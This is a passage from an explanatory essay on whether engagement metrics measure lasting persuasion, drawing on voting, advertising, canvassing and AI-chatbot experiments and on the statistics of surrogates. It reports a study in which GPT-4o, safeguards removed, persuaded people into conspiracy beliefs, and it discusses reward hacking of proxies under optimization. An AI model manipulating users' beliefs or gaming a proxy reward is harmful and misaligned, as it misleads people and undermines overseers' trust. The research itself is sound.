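Reinforcement, which strengthens a belief someone already holds, is harder to classify. A woman who is 80% sure about the tram watches forty clips in favour of it and ends up 90% sure. She has moved ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, as far as someone who went from 45 to 55, but her answer to a yes-or-no question hasn't changed. Reinforcement matters in its own right, and researchers have tested whether flattering chatbots make people's views more extreme. But an average shift alone doesn't show whether anyone changed sides, so it helps to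 also report the share of people who crossed the midpoint.

People can become familiar with a claim through exposure alone, without believing it. A viewer who watches all ten episodes of a series arguing that a lost civilization built the pyramids has the highest possible watch time and could pass an exam on the series, but may still think it is nonsense. If hearing the claim so often has made it seem a little more plausible to him, asking whether it is true should detect that change, while asking whether he remembers it would not. Another person may spend perhaps two seconds of logged dwell time scrolling past a headline about a measles outbreak, then decide a week later that the vaccine is worth having after all.

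A habit of returning doesn't require agreement. Someone can listen to the same political podcast on every commute for five years and still disagree with the host. Successful persuasion also sometimes reduces retention. If a video convinces a user that she is wasting her evenings on the app, she may delete it.

The last thing that can be mistaken for a durable change of belief is a one-off act. A man signs a petition for the tram because a friend is holding the clipboard, and within a month he has forgotten about it. If the friend's request caused him to sign, it persuaded him to act but didn't durably change what he believes. Even measuring the effect of such requests on signing requires an estimate of how many signers would have signed without being asked.

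### Clicking "I Voted" and voting

In 2010, Facebook ran an experiment that recorded both whether users clicked a button to say they had voted and whether they had actually voted. On 2 November, the day of the US congressional elections, about 60 million adult users saw a reminder to vote at the top of their feeds, with a link for finding a polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the people who had pressed it, and up to six profile pictures of friends who had pressed it. Another 611,044 users got the same reminder without the pictures, and 613,096 got no reminder. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, compared the three groups' clicks and then checked 6.3 million users against public records of who had voted. They matched users to the records in groups, using a procedure described in *Yahtzee*, so that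 individuals stayed anonymous.

| Difference in percentage points | Pictures against no pictures | Pictures against no reminder | No pictures against no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked "I Voted" | 2.08 | No comparison | No comparison |
| Clicked the polling-place link | 0.26 | No comparison | No comparison |
| Voted, according to public records | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.00 |

The table has gaps because the control group had no "I Voted" button to click. Its members voted at the same rate as people who got the reminder without pictures. Of the people who got that reminder, 17.96% clicked "I Voted", but the reminder had no detectable effect on voting. The estimated effect was zero, with a standard error of 0.28 points, so an effect of half a point either way is possible. Most of those who clicked and had actually voted would presumably have voted anyway.

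Adding the pictures raised clicking about five times as much as it raised voting. Bond and colleagues treated the click as a measure of self-expression, because the user's friends could see it and people like to be seen as voters. A team with only the click data would still have picked the better of the two reminders, since the pictures raised both outcomes, but it would have badly misjudged how much either reminder affected voting.

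The clicks may also have understated how far the effect on voting spread between close friends. For each close friend who got the reminder with pictures, users were 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote but only 0.099 points more likely to click "I Voted". The voting estimate is uncertain, because differences of up to about 0.17 points could easily have arisen by chance. Between friends who weren't close, only the clicking spread. Bond and colleagues estimated that the reminder produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends.

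*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found the main result, a significant increase in voting, even though such appeals usually have less effect in elections where people already hear many of them. The higher turnout doesn't show, in either year, that anyone came to believe something new about voting.

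### Buyers who were coming anyway

The reminder without pictures drew clicks from people who were going to vote anyway. Advertisers have the same problem. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports large field experiments at eBay, which paid search engines to show its ads beside search results. People who click on such ads often already mean to buy, so simply comparing them with everyone else overstates how many purchases the ads caused. The returns measured in the experiments were a fraction of earlier non-experimental estimates. For searches that included eBay's own name, the ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

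Someone who types "ebay" into a search engine is already trying to reach eBay. They may well click on an ad at the top of the page, but without one they can use the ordinary link below.

In a hypothetical example, a thousand people click on an ad and 100 of them buy something, so the seller credits the ad with 100 sales. The seller then stops showing the ad to a random half of searchers and finds that for every 100 sales to people who see the ad and click, there are 95 to similar people who don't see it. The ad caused five of the 100 sales. The seller overestimated its effect by a factor of twenty, even though the click count and sales records were accurate.

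The same arithmetic applies to beliefs, since many readers who click on a pro-tram column will already have agreed with it. Better prediction could make this worse, because a ranker that becomes very good at predicting clicks on such columns will tend to show them to people who already like trams. Agreement among the column's readers would then rise, but fewer of them would be left to convince.

### Two months after an argument about a conspiracy theory

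Researchers have measured durable belief change, even in beliefs considered immovable. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence, and participants rated how sure they were that it was true, from 0 to 100. The analysis of the first study covered 774 people and excluded anyone who rated their theory below 50.

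The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the participants to a conversation in which the model, which had read their reasons, tried to talk them out of the theory. The rest talked to the model about the American medical system, whether cats are better than dogs, or their experiences with firefighters. Everyone had three rounds of back-and-forth, which took 8.4 minutes on average, and then rated the sentence again.

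Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). The researchers surveyed participants again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change from the ratings given straight after the conversation. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also fell slightly and was still lower at two months. A second study of 1,553 people found an immediate effect of 12.3 points.

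Dropout is the usual weak point in a follow-up. About 32% of the treatment group and 31% of the control group were missing by the two-month survey. Costello and colleagues checked what would happen if missing participants had gone back to their original beliefs, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. However, they describe that check as covering 14% of participants, well below the share missing at two months. Applying the same assumption to everyone missing leaves roughly two-thirds of the 16.8-point effect, or about 11 points, which is still large.

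The treatment had a large effect on how sure people were of their conspiracy theory and a smaller effect on whether they believed it. After the conversation, 27.4% of the treatment group had fallen below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, the psychologist Robbie Sutton noted that most participants still believed the theory, and he is clearly right. He also doubted that the conversations had touched the psychological longings that he thinks draw people to such theories, but that can't be tested with these ratings.

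In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues later found that the result also holds for antisemitic theories, which have centuries of prejudice behind them, though some of the researchers had also worked on the earlier research. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three experiments in which 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue for or against it. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did much the same.

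Participants rated the model that argued for the conspiracy more positively than the one that argued against it, even though the two models changed people's beliefs by about the same amount in opposite directions. Someone who used these approval ratings to judge which model was more persuasive would have got the wrong answer.

A corrective conversation then reversed the new beliefs, so "durable" doesn't mean "permanent". An effect measured after two months has lasted through whatever people came across in that time, but most of them probably didn't talk with a patient, well-informed person who argued against the new belief.

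### Three months after a conversation on the doorstep

Broockman and Kalla (2016) did include an opponent. They studied volunteers and staff from two LGBT organizations who went door to door in Miami, where the county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. The canvassers talked to each voter for about ten minutes. They asked for the voter's views, showed a video with arguments on both sides, and invited the voter to describe a time when others had judged them for being different and to use that memory to understand a transgender person's experience.

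Most people don't answer the door to a canvasser, and those who do may be friendlier than those who don't. So canvassers also visited the control group, to talk about recycling. The researchers randomly assigned 1,825 voters to one of the two visits and compared only the 501 who came to the door. Since voters didn't know the topic before opening, those who opened should be similar in both groups.

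Surveys followed after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, with 385 people answering the last one. The conversations raised warmth towards transgender people by about 10 points on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale. For comparison, Americans' average warmth towards gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The treatment group remained more accepting in all four surveys. (Warmth is an attitude and not a belief, but the formula works the same way for both.)

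The first two surveys found no difference between the groups in support for the law itself. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they defined it in the question starting with the six-week survey. The treatment group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3. Broockman and Kalla had registered their reason before running that survey, which makes changing the question midway less suspect.

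In the same survey, the researchers showed everyone an attack ad from a campaign against a similar law and asked again. Support dropped in both groups, and the gap between them stayed at 0.40. By three months the ad's effect had worn off and a gap of 0.30 remained. So one message's effect faded while another's lasted, in the same people and on the same question. The evidence for the gaps after the ad is fairly thin, because they pass the usual significance threshold only on a one-sided test.

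The Miami result needed to be solid because *Science* had retracted an article by LaCour and Green on canvassing by one of the same organizations, after Broockman and Kalla found irregularities in the data. The result doesn't hold for every topic. *Can deep canvassing promote anti-carceral attitudes* describes a later trial of the same style of conversation, about jailing fewer people, which also used a placebo conversation. Support for the policies was higher after one week, but the effect had limited durability after people heard a counter-message and at six months. It is also not known how long the Miami effect lasted. Broockman told Inverse, in *Talking to Bigots Temporarily Cures Bigotry*, that he had no data beyond three months.

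Other intervals are possible, and Hackenburg and colleagues found effects of political conversations with chatbots that were still measurable after one month. Researchers who question participants only at the end of the conversation can't distinguish any of these effects from the attack ad's.

### Answers that people think are wanted

All of these belief figures come from surveys, and respondents may guess what the researcher hopes to hear. Someone who has just spent eight minutes hearing arguments against a theory knows what the exercise was for. If they lower their rating of the theory to be agreeable, the result looks the same as belief change. Asking again two months later helps only to a limited extent, because the same research team is asking the same question and people may remember their earlier answer.

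Broockman and Kalla dealt with this by hiding the connection between the surveys and the canvassing. They recruited people for what looked like a general university opinion survey, and the canvassers visited later, seemingly by coincidence. Each follow-up survey had dozens of questions on other subjects and only a few about transgender people. The researchers checked the responses for signs that anyone had linked the surveys to the visit and found none. People could still have learned from the canvassers which views are respectable and repeated them online, but not to please a particular researcher.

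Costello and colleagues couldn't hide the purpose of their conversations, so the best evidence on their result comes from varying what the model said. *Just the facts* describes experiments in which one version of the model tried to persuade people without giving any counterevidence. Its aim was just as obvious, so respondents who were only being obliging should have lowered their ratings for it too, but it had no effect. Participants might feel more pressure to give way when they have no reply to the facts, so it remains possible, though unlikely, that they were only being obliging. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that, in another follow-up, the effect didn't depend on whether people thought they were talking to a machine or a person, which makes politeness towards a person an unlikely explanation.

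Behaviour would be a better check than more answers. Costello and colleagues tried to measure it by offering each participant a petition, written by GPT-4 Turbo, against their own conspiracy theory. But independent raters judged that only about half of the petitions they checked opposed the theory. One believer in hidden aliens, for example, got a petition asking the government to be more open about aliens. The researchers dropped the measure, which left them with people's stated intentions, such as being more willing to unfollow accounts that promote the theory. These are open to the same objection as the ratings.

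## When engagement can stand in for belief change

Few teams can afford a control group and a follow-up survey for every message they might send. Engagement could replace the survey if messages that get more engagement also change more minds. That depends partly on whether messages differ more in how many people take them in or in how many of those people accept them.

### Reception and yielding

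The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into two steps. In reception, a person notices a message and understands it. In yielding, they accept it. Persuasion needs both, so the probabilities multiply:

P(persuaded) = P(receives the message) × P(yields, having received it)

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) count this model among the milestones of persuasion research. An older view left out the second step. Krugman (1965) recalled that after the First World War, people equated exposure to the mass media with persuasion. If that were true, audience size would be enough to measure persuasion.

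McGuire also used a longer list of twelve steps, which The Communication Initiative summarizes. Each step depends on all the earlier ones, so a campaign can get everyone's attention and still fail because its position is too extreme for people to accept. If 80% of the people who reached each step got through it, only about 7% would complete all twelve. Clicks and watch time are evidence about the early steps. After yielding, people must still store the new view in memory and recall it later, so durable change requires more than agreement on the spot.

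Reception is a good stand-in for persuasion when people almost automatically accept what they take in. People who have no conflicting beliefs, attitudes or habits generally accept a message that they attend to and understand, according to *Matching the Intervention to Its Intended Outcome* (2025). If a city posts a video saying that a tram stop has moved to the next street, the number of people who watched it is a decent estimate of the number who now believe it. The view count would be a much worse estimate for a video arguing that the tram is worth its cost, because many viewers already have an opinion.

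The people most likely to receive a political message may be the least likely to yield to it. The political scientist John Zaller built on the two steps, and his *Information, Values, and Opinion* (1991) extended them to citizens who hear two opposing streams of messages. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, he assumes that people who are more engaged with an issue receive more messages about it. He also assumes that people resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. The table uses invented numbers for a message that goes against its audience's leanings.

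| Interest in politics | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

Logged engagement would be highest in the high-interest group. A ranker that sent the message to the people with the highest predicted engagement would therefore favor this group, which rejects the message nine times out of ten, and neglect the middle group, where the message would change the most minds.

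### Reach times effect

The same reasoning gives the total effect of a message on a population:

Total effect = people reached × average effect per person reached

Suppose 100,000 people watch message A, which moves each of them 0.2 points on a 100-point belief scale, and 20,000 people watch message B, which moves each of them 2 points. Message A produces a total of 20,000 points of belief change. Message B produces 40,000, twice as much, with one-fifth of the audience.

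The ranking would reverse if A's lead in reach were proportionally larger than B's lead in effect per person. B's effect per person is ten times A's, so A would need more than 200,000 viewers to have the larger total effect. With the current audiences, A would also rank first if B's effect fell below 1 point. Ranking messages by reach therefore tends to give the right order when reach varies much more between messages than effect per person does. This only works if all the messages move people in the same direction. If A moved people away from the sender's position, a bigger audience would do more damage.

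A feed complicates the comparison because the ranker controls how many people are offered each message. If it had offered each message to a million users, 10% would have watched A and 2% would have watched B. Each offer of A would then have an average effect of 0.02 points and each offer of B 0.04 points, so B would be the better use of the next slot even though users are a fifth as likely to watch it. This assumes the next million users resemble the first. People who chose to watch B may have been unusually open to its argument, in which case promoting it more widely would lower its average effect.

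### Vaccine headlines on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand (2024) estimated reach and effect separately for news about COVID-19 vaccines. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes randomized experiments in which the researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed people's intentions to get vaccinated. Other participants rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The one quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful to health.

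The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links widely viewed on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. They weighted each link's predicted effect by its views. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* gives the totals for Facebook's roughly 233 million American users.

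| | Links that fact-checkers flagged as misinformation | Unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Harm per view | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated change in vaccination intentions, per user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged links did about 46 times as much harm in total as the flagged ones, though they did less per view. One Chicago Tribune headline, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID vaccine, got 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Which links did the most harm depended almost entirely on how many views they got.

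Views worked as a proxy here only because the researchers already knew which links discouraged vaccination. The whole set of links had 2.7 billion views, but a view count doesn't show whether a link discourages or encourages vaccination. The researchers learned the direction of the effect from the experiments on 130 headlines. Clicks would have been a worse proxy than views because, as MIT Sloan notes, most people who see a headline on social media probably never open the article.

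The totals also depend on how the effects of individual views add up. A change of 0.05 points per user across 233 million users comes to about 11.7 million points, or roughly 1.3 points for each of the 8.7 million views of flagged links. False claims lowered intentions by a similar amount, 1.5 points, in the experiments, so each view in the estimate appears to have about the full effect of one reading in a survey. A user scrolling through a feed may hardly notice a headline, and the tenth alarming headline probably moves a person less than the first. If so, both totals are too high, and the total for unflagged links is likely to be further off because people saw those links much more often.

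The outcome was what people said they intended to do, and the published totals don't draw on any later survey, so they are not evidence of durable change. The researchers' exploratory analysis suggested that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical links. That figure also assumes that people acted on their intentions, and it is much less certain than the finding that exposure mattered most.

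### Choosing the best of several messages

Reach aside, a campaign might want to use engagement to find the message with the largest effect per person. It could write a dozen versions, run them all briefly and keep the one with the most replies. The expected benefit over picking a version at random is

Gain = r × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and persuasion across messages, and m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The gain is in standard deviations of persuasion, the typical spread of effects across messages.

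If a message's proxy score is x standard deviations above average, its expected persuasion is r × x standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation between the two. The highest proxy score among n messages is, on average, m(n) standard deviations above average, so choosing that message gains an expected r × m(n) standard deviations of persuasion. For twelve messages, m is about 1.63, so a correlation of 0.3 gains about 0.49 standard deviations, a correlation of zero gains nothing, and a correlation of −0.3 loses about 0.49.

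Suppose the twelve versions move people by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point. Picking a version at random gives an expected 2 points. Picking the one with the most replies gives 2.49 if r, the correlation between replies and persuasion, is 0.3, but only 1.51 if r is −0.3, which is worse than a random pick. Picking with a perfect measure of persuasion would give 3.63.

The calculation assumes that expected persuasion rises linearly with the proxy and that the twelve versions are independent draws from the population of messages used to measure r. The figure of 1.63 also assumes that the proxy scores are normally distributed.

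Engagement can stand in for belief change only if the two are correlated across messages, which researchers often confuse with a correlation across people. *Message-level Claims Require Message-level Data Analyses* illustrates the error with an invented dataset of three stories, each with four readers. Across the twelve readers, those who were more absorbed in their story were also more persuaded by it, with a correlation of 0.90. But the stories whose readers were more absorbed on average were less persuasive, with a correlation across stories of −1.00. So if a platform finds that the users who watch longest also agree most, it still doesn't know whether the videos people watch longest are the most convincing.

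A campaign that measures persuasion directly with a small, noisy survey again gains 0.49 if the survey's results also correlate 0.3 with true persuasion. Only r enters the formula, and r can be low either because a measure captures something other than persuasion or because it captures persuasion with a lot of random error.

If a test's estimates correlate at 0.3 with the messages' real effects, the random error in each estimate is about 3.2 times as large as the real spread between messages. If people's answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a test with about 180 viewers and 180 controls per message would be that noisy. So for a single choice among twelve versions, an engagement metric with r = 0.3 could replace twelve small experiments.

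The survey has an advantage once there is money for more respondents. With 1,800 people in each group, r rises to 0.71 and the gain to 1.15. Adding users to an engagement test also reduces random error, but it can't raise r above the correlation between the messages' true engagement and their true persuasiveness. If that correlation is 0.3, even ten million more users won't raise r above 0.3.

Sometimes one score is noisier than another, as when one version has had a thousand views and another a million. *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) studies such choices, in which the option with the highest score may not be the best. If true values have a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of σ², the expected true value of an option with score y is y/(1 + σ²). A score of 3 with an error variance of 2 then gives an expected value of 1, while a score of 2 with an error variance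 of 0.5 gives 1.33, so the option with the lower score is the better choice.

### What makes a short-term measure valid

Medical researchers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They want to know whether a treatment lengthens patients' lives, but finding out takes years, so they measure something earlier, such as the size of a tumour. They call such a measure a surrogate.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates in 1989. Among people with the same surrogate value, the outcome should be independent of which treatment they received. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) writes this as T ⊥ Y | S, where T is the treatment, Y the outcome and S the surrogate.

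Watch time can stand in for belief change only if people who watched for thirty minutes under one ranker later hold the same beliefs, on average, as people who watched for thirty minutes under another. That is unlikely if one ranker showed documentaries about trams and the other showed cat videos. Watch time is a more plausible surrogate when a change, such as faster video loading, affects how much people watch but leaves the content the same.

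Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term measures into a prediction of the late outcome. They use an experiment that recorded the treatment and the short-term measures, and a separate dataset that recorded those measures and the late outcome. In the simplest version, they regress the late outcome on the short-term measures in the second dataset, multiply each coefficient by the treatment's effect on that measure in the experiment, and add up the products.

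The method relies on three assumptions:

- Treatment is as good as random in the experiment (unconfoundedness).
- The short-term measures together pass Prentice's test (surrogacy).
- The measures predict the outcome equally well in both datasets (comparability).

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme at four sites in California. They set aside the long-term results for one site and predicted them from the first six quarters of data on employment, earnings and benefits. The predictions were close to the programme's actual effects over nine years, but early and later employment are the same kind of outcome. The closest equivalent for durable belief change would be to predict next month's beliefs from today's, which still requires asking people what they believe.

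Companies have much more experience with surrogates for their own business outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants mostly agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the long-run metric itself. None of this evidence concerns beliefs, and the last finding counts against replacing a belief survey with clicks, because clicks are not an early reading of belief.

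Predictions from observational data can also be badly wrong. Suppose a survey finds that belief in the tram is 2 points higher for each extra hour a week people spend watching tram videos. If a new ranker adds half an hour of weekly viewing, a surrogate index predicts a gain of 1 point. But if people watch tram videos because they already like trams, the true gain could be zero. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at the music service Pandora in which several such methods gave biased estimates of the effects of advertising, sometimes with the wrong sign.

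### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can raise a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that regulators approved because it reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart problems, but later trials found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death.

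Flattery could produce the same pattern in persuasion. Suppose a video in favour of the tram has a second version that opens by telling viewers they are too sensible to be taken in by city planners. Viewers enjoy this and watch for longer, so they hear more of the argument, but they also become surer of the doubts they arrived with.

| | Plain version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched | 6 | 10 |
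| Belief gained from the argument, at 0.5 points a minute | +3 | +5 |
| Direct effect of the flattery | 0 | −4 |
| Total change in belief | +3 | +1 |

With either version, people who watch longer end up more convinced, and the flattering version makes people watch longer. A team that knew both facts would probably choose the flattering version and lose two-thirds of the video's effect.

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, analysed how such reversals arise. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* turns his analysis into three questions to ask of any surrogate. Could the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the flattery does here? Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated, as a prior liking for trams would? Could the treatment raise the surrogate in different people from those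 whose outcome depends on it?

The last possibility can cause a reversal without any direct harm. Say half the viewers already support the tram, and their belief doesn't change however long they watch. The other half are undecided and gain 1 point for each minute they watch. If flattery keeps the supporters watching for six more minutes but irritates the undecided into leaving two minutes earlier, average watch time rises by two minutes and average belief falls by 1 point.

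*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists conditions that together rule out the paradox. The outcome must tend to rise with the surrogate, the treatment must shift the surrogate's whole distribution upwards, and people who received the treatment must do at least as well as untreated people with the same surrogate value. The flattering video fails the last condition, because its viewers are 4 points less convinced than viewers who watched the plain video for just as long. To find this out, a team would have to survey beliefs in both groups, the expense it wanted to avoid. It would save money only if it checked the surrogate in a few experiments and then relied on it in many similar ones.

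A surrogate can pass Prentice's test and still hide harm to some people, because the test applies to a population as a whole rather than to each person in it. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* constructs an example.

On real platforms, reversals between short-run and long-run engagement are uncommon, but they are more likely when a change affects content quality. Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from its ranking formula for a random group of users, and the terms against clickbait and ad-filled sites mattered most. Sigerson and colleagues report that after a month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Belief change could be more prone to reversals than activity is, since clickbait and flattery affect both how long people stay and how much they trust what they hear, but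 no experiment described here tests that.

### When the proxy is optimized hard

The selection formula implies that a larger search is always better if r is positive. With r = 0.3, the expected gain rises from 0.49 standard deviations with twelve candidates to 0.97 with a thousand. In practice, a proxy that works well for choosing among a dozen messages can fail for choosing among thousands, which is one way Goodhart's law arises.

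The correlation r between engagement and persuasion mostly reflects ordinary messages. Suppose one candidate in a thousand is an insult aimed at the audience. Its engagement score is 5 standard deviations above average because everyone replies to it, but its persuasion score is 3 standard deviations below average. Because these insults are rare, they lower the overall correlation only from 0.30 to 0.28. But when a batch contains one, selecting for engagement almost always picks it.

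| Number of candidates | Chance that the batch contains an insult | Gain according to the formula | Actual expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.97 | −1.54 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 1.16 | −2.99 |

A company that tested r on a few hundred messages would probably never see an insult. Reinforcement learning can search beyond any list of candidates because it keeps changing what the model tends to write.

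*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) generalizes this point by measuring a proxy's correlation with the true goal under a base policy, which is how the system behaves before it is optimized for the proxy. Training can take the system into situations the base policy rarely reached, where the correlation may not hold. The paper calls a proxy hackable if the system that scores best on it does worse on the true goal than the base policy did, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this definition. The last two rows of the table meet it when the base policy is to choose a message at random.

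Optimization can also break the link between proxy and outcome without finding any unusual messages. Athey and colleagues describe a company that finds that people who click on its informative advertisements tend to buy. If it then chooses advertisements for their clicks, it will end up with clickbait, which attracts people with no interest in the product. They suggest adding time spent on the seller's website as another surrogate, which would probably reduce the error. A participant at the workshop on long-run outcomes described a team that knows day-7 engagement predicts day-60 engagement. If the team starts sending notifications every seven days, day-7 engagement rises, but the old relationship no longer holds.

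A penalty for moving far from the original model, such as the KL penalty common in chatbot training, helps by keeping the system closer to the behaviour on which r was measured. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a whole set of plausible proxies, each sufficiently correlated with the true goal, so that exploiting the flaws of one is not enough. Both approaches work only if the proxy is correlated with the true goal to begin with. To check whether that correlation has survived training, a company would have to run randomized belief tests on the winning messages, because a fresh sample of ordinary messages would still show a correlation of about 0.3 even if the winning messages had become insults.

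## Whether the most engaging messages persuade most

To test whether engagement predicts which message is most persuasive, researchers must measure how much engagement each of many messages drew in public and how much it persuaded people in a randomized comparison. Two American political groups have done this with small sets of videos, and an economist with several hundred product ads.

### Two tests with political videos

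The Lincoln Project, a group whose founders included former Republican operatives opposed to Donald Trump, made ads in 2020 that often went viral on Twitter. Priorities USA, a Democratic campaign group, wanted to know whether Twitter's reaction to an ad could replace a proper test. According to TheWrap's *Lincoln Project Ads Failed to Turn Battleground State Republicans Into Biden Voters*, which relays a Daily Beast report, Priorities USA showed five Lincoln Project ads to five groups of 683 people, one ad per group, and asked them how likely they were to vote and for whom. A control group saw no ad.

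Fox News, quoting the same report, gives a correlation of −0.3 between the number of likes and retweets an ad received and its effect on battleground-state voters. "Bounty", the ad that did best on Twitter, had over 116,000 retweets and persuaded the fewest people.

Five ads are far too few to establish a correlation. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.93 to 0.79, so performance on Twitter could be strongly correlated with persuasion in either direction. The negative result may also be due to a single ad, "Bounty", which came first on Twitter and last in persuasion. If the −0.3 is a correlation between rankings, the correlation among the other four ads must be +0.4.

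The ads also had different purposes. Reed Galen, a co-founder of the Lincoln Project, said the result made sense to him because the ads that drew the most attention were meant to anger Trump, and the group often didn't post its swing-state ads on Twitter. Mixing the two kinds could produce a negative correlation even if the most popular swing-state ads were also the most persuasive of that kind. The Daily Poster's *The Real Story About Never Trump* reports separate test data in which few ads by the Lincoln Project and a similar group stood out as persuasive. This supports the view that the ads were weak, but it doesn't show whether the popular ones were weaker.

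Coffman's *Putting Metrics to the Test* describes a somewhat larger test that digital strategists at Harmony Labs ran with Swayable, a company that measures how persuasive ads are. The strategists promoted 18 videos about progressive causes, from immigration to tax reform, on Facebook and recorded clicks, likes, shares and time spent. Swayable then showed 10,000 people either one of the videos or an unrelated public service film, and asked whether they agreed with the video's message and would act on it. Swayable found no correlation between a video's engagement and how much it changed viewers' opinions.

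With 18 independent videos and an observed correlation of zero, the 95% interval is about −0.47 to 0.47. That rules out a very close relationship but not a correlation of 0.3, which would be useful to a campaign. The videos also covered different subjects. People may hold firmer opinions about immigration than about tax, which would make the immigration videos look less persuasive however well they were made.

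Nathaniel Lubin, who helped design the test, told Campaigns & Elections in *Are Your Digital Ads Persuading?* that his team's most important metric was time spent, since a message can't work on people who don't watch it. The videos with the best overall results were neither the most engaging nor the most persuasive. He thought brands might see a closer link between engagement and persuasion, because people who engage deeply with a brand's material may also be more open to its influence.

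Neither test went through peer review, and Swayable has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the kind of test that engagement metrics would replace.

### Four hundred product ads

Catherine Tucker of MIT made a much larger comparison in *The Reach and Persuasiveness of Viral Video Ads* (2014), combining the view counts of about 400 video ads with 24,000 survey responses. The ads, from 2010, were for consumer goods such as clothing, electronics and fast food. For each ad, she recruited about 60 people online, showed half of them the ad and half an ad for something else, and asked everyone how likely they were to buy the product. On average, an ad was 10% less persuasive for every million views it had received.

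With about 30 people on each side, the estimate for any single ad has a standard error of roughly 13 percentage points, twice the average effect of 6.6 points. Tucker could not have said which ad was best, but she only needed to know whether effects tended to shrink as views rose, and errors in individual ads largely cancel out over 396 of them. The main estimate is still only about two standard errors from zero, so the evidence for a negative relationship is moderate.

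People who had already seen a viral ad might have had less to learn from it. Tucker's 2011 draft, *Ad Virality and Ad Persuasiveness*, tests this by excluding everyone who remembered seeing or hearing about the ad, and the relationship remains. It also holds after she excludes views of parodies and adjusts for how many websites carried the ad.

Comments followed a different pattern from views. Ads that drew many comments along with their views did not lose persuasiveness, and neither did ads whose commenters named the product. Tucker's evidence suggests that these ads spread because they were funny, while the less persuasive ones spread because they were outrageous. Whether engaging ads persuade more may therefore depend on how engagement is measured, since two metrics from the same ads can have opposite relationships with persuasion.

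Popular ads could still do more in total, because they reached more people. In Tucker's rough simulation, total persuasion kept rising until an ad had 3 to 4 million views, and only 6% of the ads got that many. Views were therefore a reasonable guide to which of a brand's past ads had sold the most, but would have misled a brand choosing which ad to pay to show to new people.

Participants had to watch the whole ad, so the results leave out any advantage an ad would gain by holding attention. In McGuire's terms, the experiment measured yielding and assumed reception. It measured stated purchase intentions within minutes of viewing. None of these three comparisons shows whether engaging messages have more lasting effects.

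### How much ads differ

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Luke Hewitt and colleagues, helps to explain what such small tests could have found. It analyses all 146 qualifying experiments that campaigns ran on Swayable's platform in the 2018 and 2020 elections, which tested 617 ads on more than 500,000 respondents. Because the archive is complete, campaigns couldn't leave out their failures.

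The table gives the average effect of an ad on vote choice, measured right after viewing, and the standard deviation of the ads' true effects after the researchers removed random error. The last column applies the selection formula from the previous section to a choice among twelve ads.

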